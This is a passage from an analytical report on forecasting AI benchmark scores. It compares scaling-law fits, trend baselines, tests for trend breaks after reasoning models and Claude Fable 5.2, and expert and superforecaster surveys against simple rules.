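They also applied the method to frontier models, including closed ones. GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, but scores on the MATH problems and OTIS Mock AIME did not. In Epoch AI's own data, scores on the MATH problems did rise with compute, so the result may depend on which models are included. Either way, a compute-based limit is more reliable for a knowledge test than for a mathematics test.

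### Do most tasks scale too irregularly to predict?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho doubt that such curves work in general. They re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and others, who had trained models of different sizes on several bodies of text. After they transformed the training loss, performance followed a straight line on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

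Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. Ten tasks appeared in both Gadre's study and a second one. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre's study but followed a clean trend in the second. The studies differed in details such as the prompts, the model architecture and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study found no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one.

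Lourie and colleagues tested whether loss predicts a task score linearly in controlled experiments with small models, so their 39% does not mean that a metadata baseline will fail on 61% of benchmarks. They counted an S-curve as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from its early part, whereas the baselines in this section assume an S-curve. Many of the 46 tasks were also narrow, and Owen had already found that single tasks are harder to predict than aggregates.

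Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, show how well prediction can work in favourable conditions. They trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, using one recipe and a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. They fitted the curve

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. After fitting it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, they predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The mean absolute error over 12 popular benchmarks was 2.0 points. It ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of school science questions, to 5.6 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

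They excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, which removes much of the flat region where Lourie and colleagues found problems. They also found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than predicting loss first, because errors compound across the two steps. But using the general factor as an intermediate step improved the frontier forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues, so such a step may be more useful when models come from many developers with different training recipes.

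Neither study tests forecasts across developers, but both are relevant to them. If a benchmark behaves irregularly even when one team controls the recipe, it will still do so when the models come from several developers. A forecaster should therefore plot past scores before trusting the curve, and be most careful with a new, narrow test on which most models still score near chance. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are like this. The 2-point error of Krajewski and colleagues is about what a developer could hope for when scaling up its own recipe, and an outsider should expect a larger error.

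### Comparing the errors

The table lists the main results. The inputs are what the forecaster has to know about the new model.

| Source | Method | Inputs | Test set | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues | Direct | Compute | Later frontier models, six benchmarks | RMSE 0.119 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Direct | Date | Same design | RMSE 0.125 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Through general factor | Compute | Same design | RMSE 0.105 |
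| Pimpale and colleagues | Through general factor | Date | Same design | RMSE 0.082 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Through Elo | Compute | Same design | RMSE 0.197 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Through Elo | Date | Same design | RMSE 0.095 |
| Calculated from the same data | Repeat the best earlier score | None | Same design, frontier by date | RMSE about 0.06–0.10 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Direct | Compute | All later models, six benchmarks | RMSE 0.102 |
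| Pimpale and colleagues | Direct | Date | Same | RMSE 0.146 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | From measured Elo | Votes on the new model | Same | RMSE 0.080 |
| Pimpale and colleagues | From measured general factor | Other benchmark scores | Same | RMSE 0.068 |
| Epoch AI | S-curve | Scaled compute | Models with up to ten times more compute, aggregate scores | Mean absolute error 6 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Power law within one recipe | Compute | Runs up to 6.7 times larger, 12 benchmarks | Mean absolute error 2.0 points |
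| Zhang and colleagues | 98% upper limit | Compute | Open models from the next period, six benchmarks | Calibration error 2.2 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Constant 98% upper limit | None | Same | Calibration error 3.6 points |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Filling gaps in the record | 1, 5 or 10 scores of the new model | 27 later models, many benchmarks | Median absolute error 9.2, 4.8 or 2.6 points |

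The first seven rows can be compared with one another, allowing for the small number of models and the different frontiers for compute and date. The next four form a second group. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that date predicts frontier models better only because the method improved, when the test models are different. The two rows from Zhang and colleagues can be compared only with each other.

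The remaining rows use different error measures and test sets. If errors are normally distributed, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error and 1.5 times the median absolute error. Owen's 6 points would then correspond to an RMSE of about 0.075, and the 9.2 points that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report when one score is known would correspond to about 0.14. Their 133 benchmarks include many on which scores vary more widely than on the leaderboard's six, and their models are newer, so the larger error doesn't mean that one test result is less useful than knowing the compute.

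Their errors after five and ten scores count the scores already revealed as predictions with no error, so the median would fall as more scores were revealed even if they didn't improve the other predictions. For a model with 25 known scores, revealing ten sets 40% of the errors to zero.

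## Checking whether the trend has changed

The baselines above assume that developers will make the next model much as they made the last ones. This assumption can fail suddenly, when a new training method gets more capability from the same compute, or gradually, when faster research brings more improvement each month than the date term allows for.

A single miss is weak evidence that the trend has changed, since individual models vary so much. Several misses in a row in the same direction are stronger evidence. If a baseline is equally likely to be too high or too low and its misses are independent, five in a row will fall on the same side only one time in 16, though in practice misses are often related.

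### The arrival of reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted one line to the reasoning models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The record rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others. The reasoning line also starts 4.7 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

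Nobody could have fitted the reasoning line in September 2024, when it had only one point. To test the older trend, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the record models available at the start of that month and extended it for a year. The extended line slightly underestimated progress. They had deliberately picked the least favourable starting date. Every model that raised the record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

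The size of the underestimate depends heavily on where the line starts. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, five models set records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A line through those five rises 2.3 points a year and predicts 131 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Adding one earlier model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, raises the slope to 9.3 points a year and the prediction to 140. Epoch AI starts its own line at GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in the data.

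The date of the break is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted a continuous line with one bend to the scores of 17 record-setting models. The slope rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year, and the best estimate for the date of the bend was April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. That whole interval is before the release of the first reasoning model. The method may have made the estimate too early, because a continuous line can't jump and has to bend early to reach scores that rose suddenly.

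Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with at most one automatically placed break, and five curves that bend upward. It backtested each shape on an expanding window, adding one AI model at a time and mainly measuring the prediction error over the following six months.

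Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others on these measures. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not determine a precise growth rate. The comparison is also biased toward separate lines, because the researchers knew by 2026 which distinction between models would matter.

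On the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A forecaster who finds a break in the ECI should therefore also look for one in the target benchmark before changing the forecast for that benchmark.

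### A run of misses without a break

A long run of misses on the same side can also come from a badly fitted line. Suppose a forecaster had fitted a new line in April 2025 to the four reasoning models that had set records by then. That line rises by 15.6 points a year. The table compares its misses with those of a line refitted after every new record. A minus sign means the model scored below the forecast. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, so they are more settled than those available at the time.

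| Record model | Released | ECI | Miss, line fixed in April 2025 | Miss, refitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | −3.7 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | −1.7 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
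| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | −1.8 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | −0.7 | +2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | −2.0 | +0.7 |

The fixed line's forecasts were too high nine times in a row. If misses were independent and equally likely to be high or low, nine on the same side would have a probability of 1 in 256, yet progress had not slowed down. The line was fitted to four models, which were too few to determine its slope, so all nine forecasts shared the same error. The refitted line missed in both directions and never by more than 2.3 points, so its misses are more useful for checking whether the trend has changed.

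### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model scored 174 on the ECI. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, predicts 167.9 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.4 to 173.9. The model scored 6.1 points above the line, which is 5.2 months of progress at the line's rate of 14.2 points a year, so the line reaches 174 in mid-April 2027. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

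The line uses the September version of the scale, while the score of 174 uses the Bayesian version introduced in November. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the switch changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. A one-point shift in either direction would put the miss between about four and six months. Mixing versions that are further apart is riskier. Between Epoch AI's earlier trend analysis and September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2's rose from 152.0 to 153.3, which reversed their order.

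Fable 5.2 is at the top of the interval, so if the straight trend still held, about one new record in 20 would score this high. Other reasonable lines give predictions closer to its actual score. A line through only the last six records in the table predicts 170.3, and the line fixed in April 2025, after nine forecasts that were too high, predicts 171.0.

Recent records have been above the trend, which makes a change more plausible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which held the record before Fable 5.2, scored 169, a level that Epoch AI's line doesn't reach until December. Together with the last three models in the table, that makes five records in a row above the trend. But as recently as September 1, the record was 2.7 points below the line, and no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 for almost three months. A forecast of a slowdown made then would have been wrong within ten weeks.

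A jump in the index may also overstate the gain in practical ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### METR's estimate of faster progress

METR's staff got better evidence on the cause by working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

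The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Growth on it since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

The public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year, and then to 174 with Fable 5.2, or 24.4 points a year, which is also 1.9 times as fast. The highest score from any developer rose 1.5 times as fast after GPT-5 Pro as before it. Part of Anthropic's faster growth was catching up, since it had fallen about three points behind the record by October 2025. METR suggests that its estimates may also differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned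 to benchmarks than other companies' models.

If the calculation stops at Claude Fable 5, the ratio is still 1.7 for Anthropic but only 1.2 for the industry. The evidence for a faster trend therefore depends much more on Fable 5.2 for the industry than for Anthropic.

METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That cause would probably persist or grow, whereas the gain from a single larger training run might not recur. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

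*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged, could also explain the change if we looked only at released models. Mowshowitz considers that explanation untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Including them also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

### Changing the baseline

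The difference between a step and a faster rate starts small and grows with time. The table shows the predictions under several assumptions for November 9, 2027, a year after the release of Fable 5.2.

| Assumption | Forecast ECI record |
|---|---|
| The old line still holds and Fable 5.2 was unusual | 182 |
| Old line, refitted with Fable 5.2 as one more point | 185 |
| One-off step, then the old rate | 188 |
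| 1.4 times the old rate from Fable 5.2 onwards | 194 |
| Twice the old rate from Fable 5.2 onwards | 202 |

The step and the doubled rate differ by 14 points after a year but by only 3.5 after three months, which is well within Epoch AI's prediction interval. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to decide between them for a model due this winter, but for one due in late 2027, that choice matters more than anything else in the forecast.

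Refitting the line to recent models only is the fastest way to adapt to a change in trend. If the forecaster had used only the last six records before Fable 5.2, the slope would have been 17.4 points a year instead of 14.2, and the forecast would have missed by 3.7 points instead of 6.1. But the slope is less certain with fewer models, and its standard error rises from about 0.6 to 1.6 points a year. A single unusual model also changes the slope more. Adding Fable 5.2 raises the slope of the 13-model line by 1.4 points a year and the slope of the six-model line by 3.4. If Fable 5.2 turns out to be an exception, the six-model line's forecasts will be much too high.

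Forecasters can instead keep the line and widen the interval. Epoch AI's interval allows for noisy scores, the scatter of models around the line, and uncertainty about the line itself, but it assumes that the trend stays straight, so it is too narrow if the trend may have changed. But wider intervals quickly become uninformative. On a benchmark that is as steep as ARC-AGI and whose difficulty is at the middle of the interval, the current width of 9.5 index points corresponds to scores from 27% to 73%. If the interval were 50% wider, the scores would range from 18% to 82%.

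A third option is to keep several possible trends and give each a probability. *METR Time Horizons* does part of this by plotting three paths for the time horizon: the original doubling every 7 months, a newer doubling every 3.5 months, and a return from the faster rate to the slower one by the end of 2026. Over a year, the slow trend multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 and the fast one by about 11.

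The probabilities are a matter of judgement, and averaging the forecasts into one number can hide the difference between them. Equal weights on the step and the doubled rate give 195 for November 2027, which would be about seven points off if either assumption were exactly right. Reporting both forecasts with their probabilities is more useful, since someone preparing for the higher one may need to act earlier.

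Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had to revise a more elaborate model after METR's report. They took the report to imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. One response was to keep the model but use only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This avoids rebuilding the model, but it relies on unlikely runs of a model that may have failed because its structure was wrong. They also list changing that structure as a possible remedy.

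#### The cost of false alarms

Ho and colleagues measured how often a simple detector of trend changes is wrong. They simulated benchmark scores, fitted a line with one bend to the best models, and counted an acceleration as detected when the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor. With moderate noise, the detector found a real doubling of the rate of improvement within two to three months. But when the simulated rate never changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

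At that rate, most alarms may be false. Suppose the trend speeds up in one period out of five and the detector always flags it. It would raise a true alarm in 20% of periods and a false one in about 30%, so only about 40% of its alarms would be true. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can miss real changes. On real data, the same detector found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just below its threshold of 2, so it would not have flagged the change that came with reasoning models.

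A sensible compromise is to widen the interval after one large miss, but to wait for further misses in the same direction, or independent evidence of a new method, before refitting the trend on recent models. By that standard, the ECI baseline needed revising in November 2026, because the run of high scores coincided with METR's findings at Anthropic. The old trend should still be given some probability, because the evidence from across the industry is weaker.

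Confirming the next change may take longer if measurements become noisier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In the simulations, increasing the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

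## Asking experts and comparing them with the baseline

Even an up-to-date baseline uses only a few facts about a model, and an expert may know many more. Psychologists have long studied whether knowing more leads to better forecasts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared human judges with fixed rules. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies and the judges in 6–16%. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Judges did worse relative to the rules when they had interview material, so richer information did not always help them.

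In an earlier tally by Grove and Meehl, also of 136 studies, the rule did better in 64, the judges did better in 8, and the two were roughly even in 64. They attributed the eight exceptions to chance and to the judges having more information than the rule used. Extra information helps most when it is rare and decisive, like the broken leg in Meehl's cinema example.

### What an expert may know

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, an early reasoning model, had raised the best known score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Anyone who had known these results a month earlier could have made a more accurate forecast than a trend line fitted to the old records.

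An expert may also know facts missing from the metadata, such as whether a company is training hard for one benchmark, whether a training run went badly, or how much computing time the testers will allow for each task. Some company employees will have seen scores from early snapshots of the model, but a forecast based on those scores no longer counts as one made before testing.

Much of what experts add is guesswork about a company's motives or how hard a test will be, and such guesses can make a forecast worse.

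### The survey for 2025

In late 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers after the year ended. Most of the 421 participants came through X and AI Digest's newsletter. About three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Because the participants were mostly junior professionals who expected fast progress, specialists in general might have answered differently.

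The forecasters also had different information. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra registered predictions on December 13, 2024, according to Planned Obsolescence, before OpenAI announced o3. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 413 ranked forecasters, of whom 138 answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. AI Digest didn't update the survey's reference scores until several weeks after opening it, and some participants apparently still reasoned from the old record on SWE-bench Verified.

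| Benchmark | Record before o3 | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

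On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the code a model starts with, and 1 is the level of human experts. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, with an RMSE of 12 points. Predicting no change from the records after o3 would have missed by 30 points on average, so the participants were right to expect large gains. The median forecast's RMSE is about the same as that of the direct methods in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, although the survey's forecasts were for a year ahead and the backtest's for only a few months. But four benchmarks are too few to establish a typical error, and the backtest used different ones.

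Some of the hits and misses are partly due to luck or measurement. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was around 30% too low before o3 and around 10% too high after it, so the overall figure was nearly perfect because the two groups' errors offset each other. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored only about 19%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so people had forecast scores on a partly different test. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the miss. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

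Some participants also gave 80% ranges. The share of ranges that contained the outcome went from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and was 81% across all five benchmarks. The overall figure is very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters, but all 684 ranges concern the same five outcomes, so one more surprise like Cybench would have lowered it noticeably.

### People against a trend line

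After the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast the best scores for January 2026 on three of the five benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison with the survey. Their paper is dated March 3, 2025, so they could have used about two months of information that most survey participants lacked. But their method made no allowance for reasoning models, whereas two thirds of the ranked participants answered after the o3 announcement.

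| Benchmark | Median of participants | Trend, strong elicitation | Trend, weak elicitation | No change from record after o3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 54% | 71.7% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 55% | 35% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | – | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.13 |

#### SWE-bench Verified

The participants' forecast was 7 points too high, the trend forecast was 6 points too high, and the no-change rule was 9 points too low. In log-odds, the errors are 0.55, 0.46 and 0.51, so the three were about equally accurate. Elsewhere in their paper, Pimpale and colleagues give the trend forecast as 85%, and the difference between their two figures for the trend is larger than the difference between the participants' forecast and the trend forecast.

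The participants sensibly argued for high forecasts on the grounds that reasoning models suit coding tasks, that companies train specifically for this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI agrees with all of this and finds it puzzling that the record stopped near 81%. It doubts that faulty questions explain this, since other analyses estimate that only 5–10% of the questions are faulty. The models it has run have also solved 87% of the tasks between them, though no single model solved that many.

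A forecaster who used the weak-elicitation trend would have missed by 27 points, because that forecast assumed a simple scaffold and the survey question was about the best published result. The choice of target would therefore have affected the error far more than the choice between the participants' forecast and the strong-elicitation trend.

#### Cybench

Every forecast for Cybench was too low. The participants' forecast was 20 percentage points below the actual score of 82%, the trend was 16 below and the no-change rule was 47 below. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 66% for January 2026 and expected scores to pass 90% around December 2026. A straight line in log-odds between those two forecasts reaches 82% around July 2026, so the best models reached that score about half a year earlier than the forecasts implied.

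A few dozen participants explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI sees two main mistakes in their explanations. Some described how hard the tasks were instead of extending past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because they would bring scrutiny. This second argument has the form of a broken leg, a special reason why the usual trend should not apply. But companies published the scores anyway. If these participants had first written down an extrapolated score and then subtracted something for secrecy, they could have seen afterwards how much the adjustment hurt their accuracy.

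#### RE-Bench

On RE-Bench, the participants' forecast was off by 0.03 and the trend forecast by 0.40. The trend was based on limited data, because METR had shared scores for only eight models and had not put much effort into eliciting their capabilities. Pimpale and colleagues warned that the trend forecast might be too conservative, and their 95% interval for when models would match human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

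People with high forecasts argued that companies would optimise for such tasks, which give fast feedback and suit reasoning models. They may have known something that the trend didn't reflect. But participants with forecasts near the median relied more on past rates of improvement, so the median's success is not clear evidence for that argument.

The trend was therefore closer on two benchmarks, and the participants were closer on one. This can't show which is better in general, because there were only three benchmarks, one was nearly a tie, and the two methods didn't have equal information.

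#### Company risk ratings

Respondents to the same survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's ratings rose in all three areas. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the rating rose, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 50% for each area would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

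The biggest miss came from the wording of OpenAI's criterion for the "high" level. Many participants argued that models would struggle to help experts develop a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach that level by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

Experts can badly underestimate AI, as they did in a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025. The 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, taken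 from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these AI questions, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

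These comparisons with simple rules pool all the questions, including ones about nuclear weapons and carbon capture. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. AI benchmarks rose quickly, so the no-change rule would probably have done badly on them. The result is a good argument for using the median of several experts, but weak evidence that a trend line beats experts on AI questions.

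#### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

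The apparent four-year error is based on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader's comment on the article points out. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one of them, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. A forecast of 14% meant about two problems. A model that solves such problems 20% of the time would get at least five out of 15 about one time in six, so part of the jump may be luck. The experts' forecast was still too low, because the question resolves to the best score, which is already at least 33%.

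From April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured a preview of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, so the public's median was already too low before the survey closed.

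If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, it rises from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December under METR's original doubling time of 7 months, and to 7.9 hours under the faster doubling time of 3.5 months. The experts' median was also 3.4 hours, so on the whole they forecast as if the slower trend would continue. But Anthropic had published its test results for Mythos Preview on April 7, two weeks before the survey opened, so there was public evidence that METR's record was out of date.

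Cotra made a similar forecast and recorded the reasoning. In January 2026 METR's longest 50% horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that Cotra raised that figure to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. By early March even 24 hours seemed clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The adjustment went in the right direction but was too small, which readers can tell only because Cotra published the baseline as well as the final figure.

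Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks, and judged in August that such milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. These predictions are harder to score. For example, Cotra gave AI only a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal or conference. Cotra at first counted that milestone as achieved, then called it ambiguous after critics objected that AI agents could find proofs but might not be able to explain them well enough for a paper.

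AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on January 25. Most of its questions concern the end of the year, so it can't yet be compared with a baseline.

#### The choice of experts

The direction of the error depends on who makes the forecast. Participants in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated AI progress, while the more enthusiastic AI Digest group sometimes overestimated it and sometimes underestimated it. Individuals who make bold public predictions tend to overestimate it. *2025 in AI predictions* checked a convenience sample of predictions about 2025 and found that most were too high. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, but Gemini 3 Pro reached only 37.2%. The article warns that people who expect impressive results are more likely to publish a prediction.

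The 2025 survey gives little support for choosing experts by their general outlook. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmarks as those who expected them later. Even good forecasters did better on some benchmarks than on others. Staff of the AI Futures Project did particularly well on Cybench, but one of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two others did worst on RE-Bench, each time because they expected too much progress. Cotra came third overall with benchmark forecasts that were somewhat too high.

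### The best score is not one model's score

All the benchmark forecasts above concern the best score by some date, which comes from whichever company happens to do best.

Suppose five developers each release a model with an expected score of 70%, and the actual scores vary around that independently and normally, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, roughly the scatter in the regression by Mertens and colleagues. The best of the five will score about 81% on average. Using a good forecast of the record score to predict the score of any one of these models would therefore give a number about 11 points too high on average.

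The best score among five models also varies about a third less than any single model's score, so surveys about records make forecasting look easier than it is for a named model. They also give experts less chance to use what they know about one company, because a setback there matters little if a competitor sets the record. The surveys above could therefore make expert knowledge about a particular model seem less useful than it is, or more useful.

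### A fair contest

No published study appears to have compared experts with a metadata baseline on the same unreleased models, using the same information. Organisers could run such a study by choosing a set of benchmarks and committing to test every new model from a fixed list of developers with the same scaffold and computing budget. For each model, they would publish the metadata and collect all forecasts before any score became public. They would have to run the tests themselves, because a company may publish only the results that make its model look good.

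Meehl's distinction between the data and the way of combining them suggests four forecasts per model:

- the baseline's, from code that the organisers fixed in advance;
- those of experts who see only the metadata, without the model's name if that would reveal too much;
- those of experts who also see the baseline's forecast;
- those of experts who see both and can use anything else they know, except test results.

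Comparing the baseline with the second group would show whether people combine the metadata better than the rule does. The difference between the third and fourth groups would show what outside knowledge adds. The organisers should assign experts to groups at random, because otherwise the better forecasters might all end up in one group. They should also score each group's median forecast as well as its members' individual forecasts, and include a rule that predicts no change.

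The contest would need many models. Suppose experts can explain a quarter of the variance that the baseline leaves unexplained, which would be impressive. If errors are normally distributed, the experts' forecast would be closer to the true result than the baseline's for only 59% of models. A test that compares squared errors would need about 110 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level. Ten benchmark scores for one model do not count as ten independent models, because a model that beats expectations on one test tends to do so on others. A contest this large might be feasible within a year or two if it included open-weight models, but it would take much longer if it covered only the leading companies' main releases.

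### Baseline first, then a recorded adjustment

Until someone runs such a contest, a forecaster can keep a smaller record of the same kind. The forecaster writes down the baseline's prediction before asking any experts. Several experts then each propose an adjustment in log-odds and give a reason for it, without seeing one another's answers. The forecaster adds the median adjustment to the baseline and saves both the original and adjusted forecasts with the date.

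An expert's reason for departing from the baseline should name something the baseline does not already include. For example, "this company has changed its training method since the models in the data were trained" may be a good reason, but "this company makes strong models" is not if the baseline has a developer effect. Sorting reasons into a few types, such as new methods, training for the benchmark, test conditions and expected secrecy, helps the forecaster see over time which types have improved the forecasts.

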